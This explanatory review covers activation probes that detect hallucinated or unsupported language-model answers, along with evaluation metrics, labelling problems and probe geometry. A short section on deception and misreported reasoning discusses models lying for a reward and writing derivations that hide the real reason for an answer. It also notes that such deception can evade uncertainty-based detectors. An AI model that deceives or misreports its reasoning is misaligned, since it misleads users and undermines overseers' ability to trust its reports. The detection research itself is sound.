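# Activation probes for detecting hallucinated and unfaithful answers in language models

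## Hidden states, probes and measures of detection

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text to estimate whether the text has a particular property. Since 2023, several research groups have trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent content that is false or unsupported (studies differ on which of these they count). The probe scores either a whole answer or each word of it, and a service could use the score to warn the reader, withhold the answer or send it for a slower check.

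*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes existing pipelines that break an answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each one and judge the claim against the search results. One sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches, so these pipelines are far too slow to check every answer as the model writes it. The main reason for the interest in probes is that they add almost no computation, because the model has already produced the numbers they read.

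### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match English words, but the German title of one of Einstein's papers, an example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), has 12 words and 27 tokens. In another example from the book, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. If it picks "all" in this example, the probability of "the" as the next token rises to 0.77.

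This procedure never revises an earlier choice. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a sentence that starts "Pluto is the smallest". This opening is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it leaves very few true endings. When they gave it to GPT-4 in March 2023, the model continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is the second largest.

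A language model has a stack of layers between its input tokens and its output probabilities. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, and each layer then adds to those numbers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, splits each layer's addition into two parts.

One part comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. According to the same paper, one further step after the last layer converts the list at the final position into next-token probabilities.

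A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state (Aiersilan, 2026, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*). A 200-token answer therefore produces 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers, none of which the user sees. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last word of an answer can carry information about the question, any documents that came with it and everything the model has written so far.

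A model's own probabilities are an unreliable guide to whether a sentence is true, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. In one comparison by Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". A classifier using that model's hidden states scored the first sentence 0.03 for truth and the second 0.62.

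### What a probe is and what it costs

The simplest probe, called a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and turns the sum into a probability. To train one, researchers collect texts labeled "supported" or "unsupported", run each text through the model and record the hidden state at a chosen layer. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This changes only the probe's weights, of which there are usually a few thousand, and leaves the model unchanged.

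Probes are quick to train. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained theirs on 15,090 answers in which human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Training took between 14 and 50 minutes for each model the probes read from. Labelling the data is the expensive part. Obeso and colleagues had a second model with web search label theirs, because paying people to check so many names and dates by hand would have cost too much.

 
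Whatever their source, a probe learns to predict the labels, and any mistakes in them become part of what it learns.

Once trained, the probe of Rathmayr and colleagues takes under half a millisecond per answer, while a pass through the model it reads from takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on average, depending on the model's size. If the probe reads the generator (the model that wrote the answer), that pass has already happened, so detection adds less than half a millisecond. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) identifies this reuse as the appeal of probes in deployment. Methods that draw several answers to the same question and look for disagreement need much more computation, at least five extra generations per question by Aiersilan's count.

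A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which customers do not get when a company sells the model through a text-only interface. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) presents a probe of this type and therefore limits its method to models whose internals the operator can inspect. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this restriction by running the finished answer through a separate open model, called an observer, and applying the probe to the observer's hidden states. The observer's pass adds 60 to 198 milliseconds.

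In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks to see how the layers differed. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer measured. They insisted that a probe must never influence the network, and left open what would happen if a network were trained to make its layers less useful to probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) applied the method to truth and falsehood with SAPLMA, a classifier that is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They reasoned that a model's state after a false sentence must differ from its state after a true one because the likely continuations differ. For example, a correction often follows "The sun orbits the Earth". They fed 6,084 true and false statements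 on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, to two models, then trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At each model's best layer, SAPLMA's accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, against 50% for guessing. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing.

### Answering from supplied documents

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation rather than relying on what a model learned in training. A search system finds documents relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer with those documents in its input. A lecture at Stanford (2026) presents the technique as a remedy for hallucination and a way to answer from private files or news that postdates the model's training.

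An answer is grounded, or faithful, if the supplied documents support all of its claims, whether or not the documents are true. A detector therefore only has to check the answer against those documents, which doesn't require outside knowledge of the world.

Models still add things that the documents do not contain. In RAGTruth, a benchmark of nearly 18,000 answers by six models, human annotators marked every unsupported passage. In the part that Rathmayr and colleagues used for testing, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported content, as did more than 50% of the answers from each of two weaker models. All six models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still train and test many probes on this benchmark.

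### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and an operator has to choose a threshold above which to flag it. Some measures judge the scores alone and others judge the flags. Six made-up answers are enough to show the difference, with higher scores meaning more suspicion:

| Answer | Score | Truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | bad |
| B | 0.81 | good |
| C | 0.64 | bad |
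| D | 0.40 | good |
| E | 0.22 | good |
| F | 0.07 | good |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random bad answer scores above a random good one. Some papers shorten it to AUC. In the example, the two bad answers, A and C, and the four good ones form eight pairs. A scores above all four good answers, and C scores above D, E and F but below B. The bad answer therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875 (a tie would count as half a pair). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The curve plots the share of bad answers caught against the share of good answers wrongly flagged at every possible threshold.

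A threshold of 0.5 flags A, B and C. Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector catches, here two out of two. The false positive rate is the share of good answers it wrongly flags, here one out of four. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here two out of three. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves only A flagged, which raises precision to 1 but lowers recall to one half and F1 to 0.67.

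Since recall depends on the threshold, a fair comparison fixes the false positive rate first. In the example, recall is 50% if the operator tolerates no false alarms and 100% if the operator tolerates false alarms on one good answer in four. Recall at a fixed false positive rate often makes a detector look weaker than its AUROC does. A linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained to spot invented names, dates and citations in the output of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.867, but at a false positive rate of 10% it caught only 64.5% of the invented items.

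Precision also depends on how common bad cases are. If half of 1,000 items are invented, the same probe catches about 322 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so 87% of its flags are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are invented, the probe at the same threshold catches 32 and raises 95 false alarms, so 75% of its flags are wrong. A similar drop appears in real results. The best single probe of Rathmayr and colleagues had an F1 of 0.763 across a test set in which 35% of the answers were bad, but only about 0.40 on the answers of two models that went wrong about 10% of the time. Its AUROC was also lower on those answers, so rarity doesn't fully explain the difference.

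AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers that a well-calibrated detector scores near 0.8, about 80% are bad. If every score in the table were halved, the ranking would stay the same and AUROC would still be 0.875, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. To compute expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of bad answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. For the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, this error was between 0.07 and 0.09 on the whole test set and as high as 0.12 on a single type of task.

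SAPLMA had this problem when Azaria and Mitchell moved from their prepared statements to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The best version still ranked the sentences passably, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 64%. A high SAPLMA score means "true", and at that threshold it classified about 70% of the sentences as true, while human judges accepted just under half. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. This required labelled examples of the new kind of text, which a service will often not have.

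High scores in the literature can come from test conditions that are easier than deployment. Aiersilan reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes on three models and four datasets. Each dataset had at most 400 items, half of them right and half wrong. The answers came from the benchmark rather than the model, and each probe was trained and tested on items from the same dataset. Aiersilan leaves transfer to other datasets for later work. In deployment, the model writes its own answers on subjects nobody has labelled, and errors may be rare. Whether an operator can trust a probe's output, at serving speed, on data unlike its training data remains an open question.

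## What counts as a hallucinated or unfaithful answer

Studies that train probes to detect "hallucinations" use different criteria for labelling them. A study may label an answer as hallucinated because the supplied documents do not support it, because it is false, because the model is uncertain, or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. An answer can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, so a high AUROC on one is weak evidence that a probe would do well on the rest.

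### Four targets for a probe

A support label records whether the answer is grounded in the supplied documents. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of documents describing a 14-day free trial that requires identity verification. These documents entail the claim that the trial lasts 14 days and contradict the claim that users need no verification. They never mention priority email support, so the claim that the trial includes it is baseless.

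Labeling an answer true or false means checking it against the world, which requires outside evidence. The usual terms do not reliably distinguish whether a claim is true from whether it is supported. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) uses "extrinsic" for claims that cannot be verified from the supplied documents, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) uses it for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training.

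Uncertainty is a property of the model rather than the text it generates. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's sampled answers to the same question differ more in meaning. Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times and used a second model to group answers that imply each other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) ln p(c). It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

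Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use semantic entropy to find what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training data.

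Semantic entropy can also serve as a training label. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict it from hidden states, so they didn't need anyone to mark answers right or wrong. The hidden states predicted semantic entropy better than they predicted correctness. On questions unlike the training data, these probes also detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness.

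However, uncertainty is a poor substitute for a label of support. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures on three open models. Every family of measures did better than guessing on short factual questions, but the results were much weaker on RAGTruth, which labels whether an answer is supported by its source documents. For Llama-2-13B's answers in RAGTruth, the best uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.69, while counting the tokens in the answer gave 0.75. One plausible reason is that a model can consistently add a well-known fact that no document mentions, so its uncertainty is low even though the fact is unsupported.

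The remaining target is missing knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by collecting six short answers from a model to each trivia question, one built from the most probable tokens and five sampled at random. It counts the model as having the knowledge if all six match the reference answer and as lacking it if none do. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B got all six right for 66% of questions, none right for 31%, and some right for the other 3%.

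They then asked the known questions again, putting different instructions before them. Depending on the model, question set and instructions, 4% to 14% of the answers were now wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

Simhi and colleagues tested the distinction between errors a model makes despite knowing the answer and errors it makes when it seems not to know. They shifted the models' hidden states in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the first kind of error and 5% to 7% of the second. The gap supports the distinction, although six answers to one wording of a question may still miss some of what a model knows.

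They also divide errors by how certain the model was, using token probabilities or semantic entropy:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. A detector that relies on uncertainty will tend to miss these high-certainty errors.

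Labels for support and truth stay the same whichever model wrote the text, so researchers can reuse them to train probes on other models. Labels for uncertainty and knowledge have to come from the model that wrote the text. When Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that two models made despite knowing the correct answer, the overlap was 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

### Deception and misreported reasoning

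Errors that a model makes despite knowing the right answer resemble lies, and Simhi and colleagues call them "dishonest" in the technical sense that the answer does not match what the model knows. Deliberate deception also requires that the model give the misleading answer because doing so serves a goal. Their experiments give no sign of such a goal, since an instruction to be accurate was enough to change the answer from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox". Farquhar and colleagues likewise treat lying in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism from confabulation. A model that told the same lie every time would have a semantic entropy of zero, so that measure would miss the lie. A model could also mislead with carefully chosen true statements, which would be labeled true.

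Researchers also use "unfaithful" for reasoning text that misreports how a model reached its answer. Suppose a question comes with a note giving the answer as C, and the model picks C because of the note but writes a derivation that never mentions it. The answer may be true and fully supported by the documents, and none of the four labels records that the derivation leaves out the real reason for it. To detect this, a researcher would have to remove the note and see whether the answer changes.

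### Hard cases

Four cases show how far the targets come apart:

| Case | Unsupported? | False? | Model uncertain? | Knowledge missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim absent from the document | Yes | No | Either | Either |
| Faithful summary of a false document | No | Yes | Either | Either |
| Real entities wrongly related | Yes, unless the document makes the same mistake | Yes | Either | Either |
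| Lucky guess | Depends on the document | No | Usually | Yes |

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts a true claim as hallucinated if the source does not contain it, such as the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record does not mention payment. Niu, Wu and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date. They tagged the marked passages that may be true so that users with a looser standard can exclude them. These make up 13.5% of all marked passages and 29% of those in question answering.

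Another of their rules treats it as an invention when a model reads a blank field in a business record as "no", as some models do. These cases make up 59% of the passages marked in GPT-4's business descriptions.

A summary that repeats a mistake in its source document is faithful. Yu and colleagues defend treating the documents as the only authority, because anyone can verify a claim by reading them, and because a company's own policy pages are better evidence about its plans than a model's memory. However, even a perfect detector of unsupported claims would not flag an answer copied from an outdated policy page.

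*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels answers one entity at a time because long answers mix accurate and invented details. But detectors that look for invented names and dates have trouble with wrong relations, because a sentence can contain only real entities and still be false. For example, it might name the wrong senator as the one who blocked a treaty. Obeso and colleagues therefore instructed their labelling model to check that each entity was correct in its sentence as well as real. When the model could not attribute an error to one entity, it sometimes marked a whole phrase. Half of the marked items in one test set were five tokens or shorter, but one in ten was 13 tokens or longer.

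If the model in the sotorasib example happens to answer G12C, a truth-based label marks the answer as correct, although the next attempt may be wrong. Semantic entropy would still be high. For their short trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues removed most such cases by keeping only questions that a model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use, which includes questions the model answers inconsistently.

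### Human labels in RAGTruth

To build RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave the six models the same 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions from three web passages, described restaurants and nightlife businesses from structured records, or summarised news articles. The annotators, who had degrees in English, communications or related fields, classed each unsupported passage as a conflict with the source or an addition to it, and as evident or subtle. For example, writing that a restaurant takes reservations when its record gives "false" for them is an evident conflict, while writing "cooked onions" when a recipe lists onions is a subtle addition. The annotators marked 14,289 unsupported passages, and 43% of the answers contained at least one.

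Two people labelled each answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on which passages were hallucinated. When their labels differed considerably, the answer received a third review.

Two annotators can agree and still both miss the same errors, and RAGTruth's annotators seem to have missed many. Yu and colleagues report that a later relabelling of 408 answers, called RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. They also used a language model to recheck RAGTruth's whole evaluation set, and two of them reviewed the 1,546 answers where it disagreed with the original labels. They found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels had.

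Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard rather than oversights, since people can reasonably disagree about "cooked onions". Even so, when a detector correctly flags an unmarked passage, the flag is scored as a false alarm, and a probe trained on the original labels learns to treat such passages as supported.

### Machine labels in LongFact++ and elsewhere

LongFact++ is a set of prompts about specialised topics, notable people, research literature and landmark court cases. It is about ten times as large as the earlier LongFact, which has 2,280 prompts. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, pick out the entities in models' answers to the prompts and label each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can get the same label as an invented one.

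A person who checked 50 of these items agreed with the labelling model on 84%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues reworded Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The model caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every inserted error that it picked out to label, and missed the rest because it never picked them out.

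These figures probably overstate how reliable the labels are, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on each dataset and got an F1 of 99.6% when a model had invented the errors on request, but only 66% to 69% when the errors occurred naturally.

Other studies use models to label answers written from supplied documents. *LEMON* (2026) extended RAGTruth to three newer generators and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to label their answers. In a sample the researchers checked, the labeller's errors were mostly false alarms, and it rarely missed a clear hallucination, whereas RAGTruth's human labels tend to miss hallucinations.

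Coarse labels add another kind of error. *CORTEX* (2026) uses HalluRAG, a dataset in which GPT-4o labeled only whole sentences. To train a detector that scores single tokens, the paper marks every token in a flagged sentence as hallucinated, including the correct ones.

### How wrong labels limit a probe

Suppose a set of LongFact++ answers contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them invented, and the labelling model errs at the rates found in the Wikipedia check. It would label 161 of the invented entities as hallucinated and miss the other 39. It would also wrongly flag 126 of the 800 real entities, so 44% of the 287 entities labelled as hallucinated would be real.

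Measured against these labels, a detector that flagged all 161 invented entities and none of the 126 real ones would have a recall of only 56% and an AUROC of 0.78, because the real ones were also labelled as hallucinated. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.3-70B scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.867. This may be because invented entities are more common in their test set than in this example, or because the labelling model makes fewer mistakes on real answers. The probe may also have learned to predict some of the labelling model's mistakes, which would raise its score without making it better at detecting invented entities.

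The 39 overlooked entities are harmful in training because they are treated as ordinary text, which leads the probe to give invented entities a low score. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by giving tokens outside the labelled entities a tenth of the weight.

Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. More data can largely average out random mistakes because they don't push a probe in a consistent direction. If a labelling model regularly flags obscure but real citations, though, the probe can learn to treat obscurity as a sign of invention. Chen and colleagues found that label errors that depended on the example hurt detection significantly, while random errors did not. If the test labels come from the same source, they repeat the pattern, and a probe that has learned it scores too high. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 test answers with a stronger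 model, Claude Opus 4, the AUROC of their probes rose by about 0.01. This is somewhat reassuring, but both labelling models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes.

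## How a probe turns a hidden state into a score

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state plus a constant, which makes 4,097 values to choose for Llama-3.1-8B. If h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant, the probe's output is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weighted sum w·h plus the constant b is called the logit, and the function σ maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

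Each hidden state is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, and the logit depends only on how far along that direction the point lies.

### Fitting the weights

The usual measure of error, or loss, is cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a bad answer and y = 0 for a good one, the loss on one example is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

A bad answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Fitting the probe means searching for the weights that give the lowest average loss.

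The formula also works when y is a fraction. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes to estimate the risk of an error from the question alone, before the model writes anything. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were wrong as the label. A question the model got wrong four times out of ten was labeled 0.4, instead of being labeled right or wrong based on a single answer. On SQuAD, a set of short-answer questions, this raised AUROC for all five models they tested. The smallest gain was from 0.852 to 0.857, and the largest was from 0.732 to 0.780.

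A probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can match its labels by fitting coincidences in the data. L2 regularization discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a weight stays large only if that improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Many papers give the strength as C, which is inversely related to λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The penalty applies equally to all weights, even though the numbers in a hidden state vary on very different scales. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore rescale each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting.

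### The mean shift and the Fisher direction

The simplest way to choose a direction requires no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of the good answers, μ₀, from the average hidden state of the bad answers, μ₁. The difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the mean-shift direction. It points from the typical good answer to the typical bad one, but it does not account for how hidden states vary within each class.

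A made-up example with two numbers per hidden state shows why that matters. Suppose the first number is on average 1 higher for bad answers than for good ones, and the second has the same average for both, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, each number has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise when the subject is obscure.

A probe along δ uses only the first number. To turn this into an AUROC, let J be the squared gap between the class averages of the score, divided by the score's variance within a class. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, give the formula

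AUROC = Φ(√(J/2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula is exact when the difference between the scores of a random bad answer and a random good one is normally distributed. Along δ the gap is 1 and the variance is 1, so J = 1 and the AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

The direction that maximizes J is the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances within a class and of how each pair of numbers varies together. In the example,

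Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22),

which is the same direction as (1, −0.8). The new score is the first number minus 0.8 times the second. The gap between the classes is still 1, because the second number has the same average in both. But the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so J rises to 2.78 and the AUROC to Φ(1.18) = 0.88. The second number is useless on its own, with an AUROC of 0.5. It helps because it measures the obscurity that also affects the first number, and subtracting it removes most of that noise.

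The improvement depends on knowing the correlation. If a small sample happened to give an estimate of −0.8 instead of 0.8, the same recipe would add the second number rather than subtract it. The variance would be 2.92 and the AUROC 0.66, which is worse than ignoring the second number. A real hidden state with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million variances and covariances, too many to estimate well from a few thousand answers. Shrinkage discriminant analysis therefore pulls the estimated covariance matrix toward a simple one without correlations. Regularized logistic regression, the probe described above, makes a similar compromise. A very strong penalty leaves its weight vector pointing almost along δ, and a weaker one lets it correct for correlated noise.

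### How much of the signal is a mean shift

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured these pieces separately in real models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets of good and bad answers (TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial), and averaged the results over the nine combinations:

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
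| Everything except δ | 0.499 |
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| All directions, logistic regression without regularization | 0.928 |
| All directions, logistic regression with L2 regularization | 0.952 |

The single direction δ, which needs no fitting, reaches an AUROC of 0.834, about three quarters of the way from guessing to the best probe's 0.952. Shrinkage discriminant analysis closes 73% of the remaining gap. It uses the same difference in means as δ and adds only a correction for correlated noise, as in the two-number example. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like complicated structure in hidden states comes from the difficulty of estimating covariances. In one check that supports this, they rescaled the hidden states to remove all estimated correlations before fitting, which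 amplifies noise in directions that barely vary. The regularized probe's AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.790.

Removing δ would give a score close to 0.5 on any data, because it makes the averages of the two classes identical, and logistic regression on two such classes has its lowest loss when every weight is zero. The 0.499 is therefore weak support for Lee and colleagues' claim that the mean shift is necessary for detection. It also doesn't show that the other directions are useless. In the two-number example, the second number scores 0.5 alone but raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 when used with the first.

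The signal is also spread across many of the numbers in the hidden state. A probe limited to 200 well-chosen numbers, about 5% of the total, still reached 0.933, and one limited to 100 numbers picked at random reached 0.840. When Lee and colleagues repeated the selection on five different parts of the data, only four of the top 20 numbers appeared every time. A large weight in a probe is therefore poor evidence that the number it multiplies has a special role in hallucination.

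All these results come from prepared answers. The datasets supply good and bad answers, and the model only reads them. Lee and colleagues also ran a small pilot with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself to TruthfulQA questions, 370 of them hallucinated. On prepared answers to this benchmark, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied δ from the prepared answers to the model's own, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the mean-shift directions of the two sets were almost at right angles. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work well, but it would have to find a different direction. (Directions differ between datasets too.)

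### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the capacity

A probe's builder must choose which layers and tokens it reads. The middle layers usually work best. Aiersilan found that linear probes on three natural-language benchmarks performed best between layers 13 and 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 for Qwen. Lee and colleagues' probes averaged 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer. The last layers may do worse because they feed directly into the next-token probabilities, so information about the next word dominates their hidden states.

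Rathmayr and colleagues, who read the hidden states of an observer model, also got their best results from layers just past the middle of the network. Using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. But they searched only the upper half of each network, and the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B was the earliest one they tried, so an earlier layer might do better.

The choice of tokens mattered more. Rathmayr and colleagues compared three options in a cross-validation on 5,000 training answers, which gave lower scores than their final probes reached:

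| Hidden state given to the probe | AUROC across four observers |
|---|---|
| Average over all tokens of the answer | 0.733–0.803 |
| Second-last token of the answer | 0.632–0.703 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.522–0.524 |

Averaging the hidden states across tokens (mean pooling) beat using only the second-last token by 0.100 to 0.123 when each method used its own best layer, and it did better at all 28 combinations of layer and observer. The average excluded the documents and the question because faithful and unfaithful answers based on the same documents share those tokens.

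The result in the last row was almost inevitable. RAGTruth's six generators answered the same inputs, so the observer's hidden state just before the answer is the same for all six answers to an input. A probe can use that state to detect that an input is difficult, but not to separate the good answers to that input from the bad ones.

Mean pooling is not always necessary. Aiersilan and Lee et al. used only the last token's hidden state and still got high scores, but mostly on short answers. RAGTruth answers are longer, and an unsupported phrase may come so early that the last token's hidden state barely reflects it. Averaging can also dilute the signal, since a five-token fabrication in a 200-token answer makes up only 2.5% of the average.

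A probe's capacity is its freedom to fit the training data. Rathmayr and colleagues first fitted all of each probe's 2,048 to 5,120 weights to 15,090 answers with the default regularization. The probe for the largest observer, Qwen2.5 14B, reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data. On new answers, the four probes scored between 0.786 and 0.851. The weak regularization also reversed the ranking of the observers. Among the three Qwen models, the smallest did best and the largest worst, because larger models have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights with which to overfit.

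Principal component analysis fixed the problem. It finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and the probe uses only the first 512 of them. Test scores rose by 0.028 to 0.102, the gap between training and test scores shrank to about 0.01, and the largest observer scored highest. A stronger L2 penalty, chosen using the training data, worked slightly better still, with AUROCs of 0.886 to 0.900 using every number in the hidden state. Either method is enough, but a probe with neither can badly understate what the hidden states contain.

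Keeping too few components would risk discarding δ, because principal component analysis ignores the labels and δ accounted for less than 3% of the total variance in Lee and colleagues' data. On TruthfulQA, five directions chosen for their variance gave an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.926 for five chosen using the labels.

Numerical precision also affects a probe's performance. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a probe at a different precision from the one they had trained it at, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

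### EigenScore: measuring the spread of sampled answers

Other methods use hidden states without a trained direction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, which resembles semantic entropy but measures the differences between hidden states instead of sorting the answers into groups by meaning. It works as follows:

1. Sample K answers to the same question (ten in their main tests).
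2. For each answer, take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer.
3. Build a K × K covariance matrix Σ, in which each entry measures how closely the hidden states of two answers match.
4. Add a small constant, 0.001, to the diagonal so that the next step works even if two answers are identical.
5. Compute (1/K) ln det(Σ + 0.001·I), where I is the identity matrix. This equals the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how far the answers spread in independent directions.

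For two answers whose hidden states each have a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.99 gives eigenvalues of 1.991 and 0.011 and a score of −1.91. A covariance of 0.2 gives eigenvalues of 1.201 and 0.801 and a score of −0.02. The higher score indicates more disagreement between the answers, and so a greater risk of hallucination.

On LLaMA-7B's own answers, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA and 0.815 on SQuAD, compared with 0.748 and 0.749 for a measure of how many words the sampled answers share. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, a simple measure based on token probabilities scored slightly higher, at 0.836 compared with EigenScore's 0.827. Sampling more answers improved results up to about 15 samples.

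Like semantic entropy, EigenScore misses mistakes that a model repeats every time. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping unusually large and small values in the hidden states while the model writes, expecting this to make the model less overconfident. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012.

EigenScore's AUROCs in Aiersilan's comparison were 0.433 to 0.529, far below those of the linear probes, because the test doesn't suit the method. The test paired most questions with one right and one wrong answer from the benchmark. EigenScore depends only on the question and the model's own samples, so it gives both answers the same score and its AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch.

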